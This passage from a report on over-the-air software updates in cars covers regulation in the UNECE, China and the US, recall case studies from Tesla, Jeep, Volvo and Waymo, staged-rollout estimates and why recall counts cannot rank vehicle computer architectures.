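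Both documents make the safety case part of the law. They rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring of cars in use than on pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Carmakers must have safety management that is audited and covers the system's whole life, and must show that their simulators and other test environments are credible. UN News (2026) gives virtual test tools as an example of such environments. The system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

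Regulators have left some of the hardest questions about updates for a second phase, with proposals due by January 2029. The work list in GlobalAutoRegs includes "system updates and thresholds" and end-to-end AI. Japan has pointed out that investigators may be unable to reproduce an end-to-end model's decision or find its cause after a crash. The Netherlands has proposed auditing how companies train, test and change their models, partly to avoid a new approval for every model update. That would speed up releases but leave more of the judgement about each model to the company that wants to release it.

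The UK has raised the possibility of approving an automated driving system separately from the car, as suppliers can already get approval for lights or tyres. Like a modular safety case, this would avoid repeating the same assessment for each model. Separate approval could also make it unclear whether the supplier or the carmaker is legally responsible when the system and the car fail together.

#### China

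China has required carmakers to file over-the-air updates with its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology since 2022. If an update does not affect safety, energy use, emissions or theft protection, they can release it once they have filed it. If it does, they must also submit test evidence, and if it changes a technical value in the car's official registration, they must have the registration changed first. Updates to automated driving at Level 3 or above need the ministry's approval. An update that repairs a safety defect also counts as a recall, which China's market regulator supervises.

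Most driver assistance is Level 2, so updating it usually requires a filing and evidence, not the special approval for automated driving. This affects a large share of the market, as 王 (2026) reports in *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* that over 60% of new cars in China have advanced driver assistance.

A mandatory Chinese standard for automated driving was complete and awaiting approval in June 2026. It will add more detailed technical requirements for Levels 3 and 4 and stricter rules on informing and training users, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

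#### The United States

In the United States, a carmaker certifies that its vehicles meet the federal safety standards and can release an update without prior approval from NHTSA. The agency can investigate afterwards. If the carmaker or NHTSA finds a safety defect, the carmaker must carry out a recall, which may be another over-the-air update. States can separately require permits for driverless services, as California does.

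The federal standards include no general test of how well a car drives itself, so a carmaker does not have to pass one after retraining its driving network. NHTSA is preparing new guidance on automated driving, which may include chapters on safety cases, safety management and improvements after release. It opened a public consultation on 31 July 2026 that is due to run for a year. The guidance will be voluntary, so carmakers will still decide when an update is ready.

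## What failed and repaired updates show

A US carmaker that finds a safety defect has to send NHTSA a recall report. These reports describe the fault, give the number of cars and often include a day-by-day account, so they are among the best public records of updates that went wrong. But carmakers write them about their own mistakes and seldom explain why their tests missed the fault.

### Tesla: two chips that lost contact

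Late on Saturday 23 October 2021, Tesla sent release 2021.36.5.2 to customers who were testing an early version of its most advanced driver assistance. The next morning, some reported false collision warnings and unnecessary emergency braking.

Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) traces the fault to two chips in the car, one of which sleeps in some standby modes to save power. With the new release, the chips could lose contact when the car woke up. The neural networks that process video on the chip that had been asleep then ran irregularly and sometimes calculated negative velocities for other vehicles.

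A negative velocity presumably means that the other vehicle is coming towards the car. Suppose one car is following another 60 metres ahead, and both are travelling at 30 metres per second. If the rear car's software calculates the front car's velocity as −10 metres per second, it will predict a crash in 1.5 seconds. Braking hard would be the right response if that velocity were correct, so the later stages of the loop may have worked as designed even though the loop had lost its valid and fresh inputs.

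Within hours, Tesla cancelled the release for cars that had not yet installed it. On cars that had, it switched off collision warnings and emergency braking or restored older software. By Sunday evening, its engineers could reproduce the fault reliably and had written a correction, which they tested overnight and began sending out on Monday morning. In its first filing, on 29 October, Tesla reported that all but 17 of 11,704 cars had the correction. The final count was 11,728 cars, all repaired by 12 November. Tesla had received 39 customer reports and knew of no crashes or injuries.

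### Jeep: a modem unit that could stop the car

On 10 October 2025, some owners of Jeep Wrangler plug-in hybrids installed what WardsAuto describes as an infotainment update. Some of the cars then lost drive power. One owner told The Drive that she could not drive out of her neighbourhood without the car losing power.

The update contained new software for the telematics unit. FCA US, the US arm of Stellantis, reported in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025) that this software could leave communication with the hybrid control processor incomplete. The processor, which helps run the drive system, could then reset while the car was moving, without warning the driver. The recall covers 24,238 cars.

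The system did not meet two loop requirements. The hybrid processor had no safe response to an incomplete exchange of data, and a less critical unit was able to make a more critical one fail.

A Jeep representative warned owners on an internet forum on 11 October, and Jeep soon withdrew the update. The company's safety office opened its investigation only on 14 October. NHTSA phoned the same day to say it had received more than 200 complaints. FCA US filed the recall on 17 October and knew of no accidents or injuries.

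By then the company had introduced an interim measure, which it calls "an update to the backend policy". It had no final remedy, and in *Loss of Drive Power from Over-The-Air Software Update* (2025), NHTSA told it to file an amended report describing one. NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026) still listed the recall as having no available remedy in February 2026. Jeep stopped the immediate danger within a week, but a complete repair took more than three months.

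### Volvo: a brake pedal with no effect

Volvo's plug-in hybrids and electric cars have a driving mode in which the car slows by regenerative braking when the driver lifts off the accelerator. In 2025, some of these cars could lose their hydraulic brakes after coasting downhill in this mode for at least 90 seconds. If the driver then pressed the brake pedal, no pressure built up.

Volvo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V392* (2025) attributes drivers' loss of control over the brakes to a faulty software change in the brake control module, a dedicated ECU made by Continental. Drivers got no warning. Volvo had received three reports of related accidents, none with injuries. This failure is especially serious because most driver assistance relies on the driver as its fallback.

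| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 April | Volvo releases software version 3.5.14 |
| 13 May | First report of the symptom |
| 11 June | Volvo reproduces the fault |
| 12 June | Volvo warns owners and files the recall |
| 16 June | Volvo launches the repair |
| 15 July | About 1,000 cars still lack it |

The corrected software was not ready on 12 June. In *Recall R10329* (2025), Volvo told dealers to stop delivering affected cars and announced an app message asking owners not to use the driving mode.

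Volvo's first filing covered 14,014 cars, and its amended filing covered 11,469. *R10329 BCM2 Software* (2025), a Volvo parts bulletin, adds 1,986 cars in Canada. It also explains that cars from model years 2020 to 2024 were affected only if they had received a replacement brake module. To find those cars, Volvo needed to know which brake module each car contained, as well as its model and age.

Accounts differ on how the faulty software reached the cars. NHTSA traces the defect to an over-the-air repair for rearview cameras. But InsideEVs reports that only dealers could install version 3.5.14, and that its release notes listed a less stiff brake pedal after starting the car. The same version changed lane keeping, road-sign information and tyre-pressure monitoring. Putting so many changes in one release makes it harder to see which ones need a full set of brake tests.

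### Centralisation, coupling or testing

| | Tesla | Jeep | Volvo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the fault arose | Between two chips in the car | Between two separate control units | In a dedicated brake ECU |
| Effect | False emergency braking | Loss of drive power | Loss of hydraulic braking |
| From release to first repair | 2 days | Up to 7 days, interim only | 52 days |
| Cars × days before that repair | Up to 23,000 | Up to 170,000 | Up to 600,000 |

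The last row multiplies the number of recalled cars by the days before a repair was available. The true figures are lower, because not every car received the faulty software on the first day. By this measure, the Volvo fault had by far the greatest exposure, although its recall covered the fewest cars.

Only the Tesla fault can plausibly be blamed on centralisation. The release went to people testing advanced driver assistance, but it also disturbed emergency braking, apparently because both relied on the same video networks. A separate emergency-braking ECU beside the camera might not have been affected, but separate ECUs can also lose contact with each other when one wakes from sleep.

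Jeep's fault began in the telematics unit. Separate hardware did not protect the drive system, because the hybrid processor that controls it depended on messages from the telematics unit. WardsAuto inaccurately calls this processor the car's central computer.

Volvo's fault did not require a shared computer or a second unit, so dedicating a controller to braking does not by itself make it safe. The same mistake could have been just as dangerous in a central computer's braking software. Stellantis also had a software defect in its anti-lock brakes, and recalled more than 80,000 Ram pickups over it in November 2026 (Gunn, 2026, *83,000 Ram pickup trucks recalled for after problems with brake software*).

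Testing missed the fault in all three cases, but that is almost true by definition of any fault that reaches customers. How hard each fault was to find is more informative. Tesla's engineers reproduced theirs within a day, so a routine test that woke the car from each standby mode would probably have caught it. Jeep's fault also seems to have been easy to trigger, given the number of early complaints.

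Volvo's fault was harder to find in testing. Reproducing it takes a minute and a half of coasting downhill without touching the brake pedal, which at 50 km/h covers 1.25 kilometres. Few test tracks have such a hill, but a hardware-in-the-loop bench can simulate one of any length. Engineers still have to think of that test, or run long, varied drives on the bench without looking for a particular fault.

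### Whether a smaller first group would have helped

Tesla's early-access group worked as the first stage of a staged rollout. If the release had gone to a million cars and drawn reports at the same rate, Tesla would have received about 3,300 reports in the same time, and many more drivers would have braked for no reason.

The next table estimates how many reports each company would have received if it had first sent the update to a small fraction of the cars it later recalled.

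| | Actual reports | With 10% of the cars | With 1% of the cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 39 in 2 days | 4 | 0.4 |
| Jeep | More than 200 in 4 days | 20 | 2 |
| Volvo | 1 in 18 days | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Sending the update to 10% of cars first would almost certainly have revealed Jeep's fault within days and spared about 21,800 cars. For Tesla, a first group of 1% might have been too small to reveal a fault over a weekend.

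Updating a small group of cars first would have done little to reveal Volvo's fault. The first report might have taken about 180 days with a tenth of the cars, and about five years with a hundredth. These estimates are very rough because they rest on a single report. A small group would have put fewer cars in danger, but only while Volvo kept the group small.

Isolation would have helped most in the Jeep. If the hybrid processor had ignored incomplete data from the telematics unit and kept running, the owner might have lost a phone feature instead of drive power. In the Tesla, a check on the age and regularity of the video results could have switched off emergency braking before it acted on them. That would have removed some of the car's protection but prevented it from braking without cause.

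Memory partitions and reserved processor time would not have helped in the Volvo, because the error was in the braking software itself. An independent monitor could have detected that the driver was pressing the pedal and brake pressure was not building, but it would also have needed another way to slow the car.

### Waymo: repairs that reached every car

Waymo owns its driverless taxis, so it can install a repair in all of them without waiting for customers. Its recalls are a good test of what happens when every car gets the new software.

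One of them began with an August 2025 release that changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. Waymo's cars already had a feature that keeps them from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights as blocking the bus and make it drive on. The older feature had not caused this before, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The BMW experts had often not known about this kind of dependency between features.

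Waymo recorded the first case on 22 September, found the cause in October and installed a correction in all 3,067 affected systems between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry a year later into whether the correction had worked, because most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the correction was in place.

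The freeway recalls followed a similar course. In April and May 2026, Waymo's cars entered construction zones 13 times, six in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) explains that the software either failed to recognise the zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving and updated its cars between 16 and 29 June. The new software recognised construction zones better and slowed the car when it detected a possible one. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June.

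Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that eight more cars drove in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more did so on 9 November. The next day, a Waymo car briefly used the shoulder to try to pass police who were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company stopped freeway trips nationwide. It then recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. Nobody was hurt in the closed-lane events. At the end of November, Waymo still had no software remedy.

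A second recall, filed on the same day, concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. One car followed an officer's directions and then had a collision after something briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo finished that update on 6 November, almost two weeks before filing the recall.

The software in these cars misjudged situations, but nothing had broken, so the faults fall under ISO 21448 rather than ISO 26262. They have little to do with how the computers are arranged. Waymo could not be sure that a correction covered every similar situation. Keeping the cars off freeways is cruder than correcting the software, but it removes the danger there immediately. A carmaker could switch off an automated feature in private cars in the same way, although this would displease owners who had paid for it.

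### How many recalls involve software

Digital Dealer, a trade site for car dealers, reports 119 US recall campaigns for software-related problems in 2025, covering 8.2 million vehicles. That is 13% of vehicle recalls and 28% of recalled vehicles in NHTSA's totals for the year. *Weekly Recalls* (2025), from AutoSoftToday, a small site that tracks software recalls, put the share at 22% of recalls by 10 September. The two sources cover different periods and probably define software recalls differently. For example, the repair for a rearview camera that goes blank may involve software, a new part or both.

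NHTSA's figures for remote repairs are more consistent. They cover recalls that carmakers repaired at least partly over the air.

| Year | Vehicles recalled (millions) | In recalls with an over-the-air repair (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 28.9 | 2.0 | 7% |
| 2022 | 31.0 | 5.2 | 17% |
| 2023 | 34.8 | 2.7 | 8% |
| 2024 | 29.4 | 6.8 | 23% |
| 2025 | 29.3 | 4.4 | 15% |

Most recalled vehicles therefore still need a workshop visit. The share repaired over the air has no steady trend because a few companies account for most of it. Tesla had 5.1 million of the vehicles with over-the-air repairs in 2024, but only 0.7 million in 2025.

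Even software faults often require a visit to a dealer. AutoSoftToday's *Q1 2026 Recall Roundup* lists 39 software campaigns in the first quarter of 2026, of which only 15 allowed an over-the-air repair. But those 15 covered 5.8 million of the 7.1 million vehicles involved.

### How quickly owners get the repair

The average share of vehicles repaired was 73.4% for all vehicle recalls that began in 2024, usually after at least five quarters of reporting. Comparing this figure with repair rates for over-the-air updates is not quite fair, because cars that can receive them tend to be newer, and owners of newer cars visit dealers more often. NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) gives a repair rate of around 87% for vehicles up to three years old.

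Tesla repaired more than 99.8% of the affected cars within four days of starting, but their owners were early-access customers who had volunteered to test new software. Volvo's owners are probably more typical.

| Volvo's brake repair | Cars still without it | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 15 July 2025 | About 1,000 | 91% |
| Report of October 2025 | 375 | 96.7% |
| Report of January 2026 | 141 | 98.8% |
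| Report of April 2026 | 82 | 99.3% |

The later figures come from Volvo's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V392* (2026). Within 29 days, Volvo had repaired a larger share of its recalled cars than most recalls of young vehicles ever reach. This strongly supports remote repair, though Volvo's dealers could also install the software and NHTSA had published an urgent warning.

The last few cars in a recall take much longer to get repaired. An earlier recall concerned a fault in the same type of Volvo brake module. The fault could disable anti-lock braking and stability control. Almost three years after the first notices to owners, 38 of 27,457 cars were still unrepaired, according to Volvo's *Recall Annual Report 23V012* (2026).

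Repairs can be delayed because the driver may have to start the installation. NHTSA told Volvo owners to download the repair once the car's display showed that it was ready. Waiting for permission is harder to defend when the brakes may stop working than when the update adds a music app. But installing brake software without asking could be dangerous if the owner needs the car at that moment, so the carmaker might do better to block the affected driving mode first.

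Remote delivery also doesn't shorten the time needed to diagnose a fault and develop a repair. Volvo took 29 days from the first report to reproduce its fault, then another 29 days to repair 91% of the cars.

### Why recall counts cannot rank architectures

Recall counts are a poor way to compare centralised cars with older designs, because they depend on too many things besides the architecture.

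Recall totals can count the same cars more than once. NHTSA counts 837,771 Volvos in recalls with over-the-air repairs in 2025. According to AutoSoftToday's *2025 Automotive Software Recalls*, Volvo recalled 413,151 cars in May because of their rearview cameras, then replaced that recall in December with a new one for the same cars. Counting those cars twice and adding the 11,469 with the brake fault gives exactly NHTSA's total.

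A single company can also account for a large share of a year's recalls. Ford ran 146 campaigns in 2025, covering 45% of all recalled vehicles, while no other carmaker ran more than 41, according to Auto Remarketing's *One automaker accounted for almost half of 2025’s recalled vehicles, report finds*. Ford sells many cars, and most of them have separate ECUs. The figures do not show whether those ECUs caused the recalls, or whether Ford built its cars less carefully or searched harder for defects than its rivals.

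The regulator also affects the count. Recalls that NHTSA influenced covered 14.8 million vehicles in 2025, up from 8.8 million in 2024, while the total number of recalled vehicles hardly changed.

Connected cars may also look worse in recall counts because their makers find more of the faults. Suppose an older design has 20 dangerous software faults and its maker discovers five of them, while a centralised design has ten and its maker discovers eight from data the cars send back. The centralised design would have more recalls but two undiscovered faults, compared with 15 in the older one.

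Finally, a recall count gives a warning-light recall the same weight as a brake recall. A fair comparison would cover cars of similar age and include the number of dangerous failures per kilometre, their severity and how long each car went without a repair. It would also require data on how each car's computers are arranged. NHTSA's recall form has fields for the faulty component and its manufacturer, but not for the car's E/E architecture.
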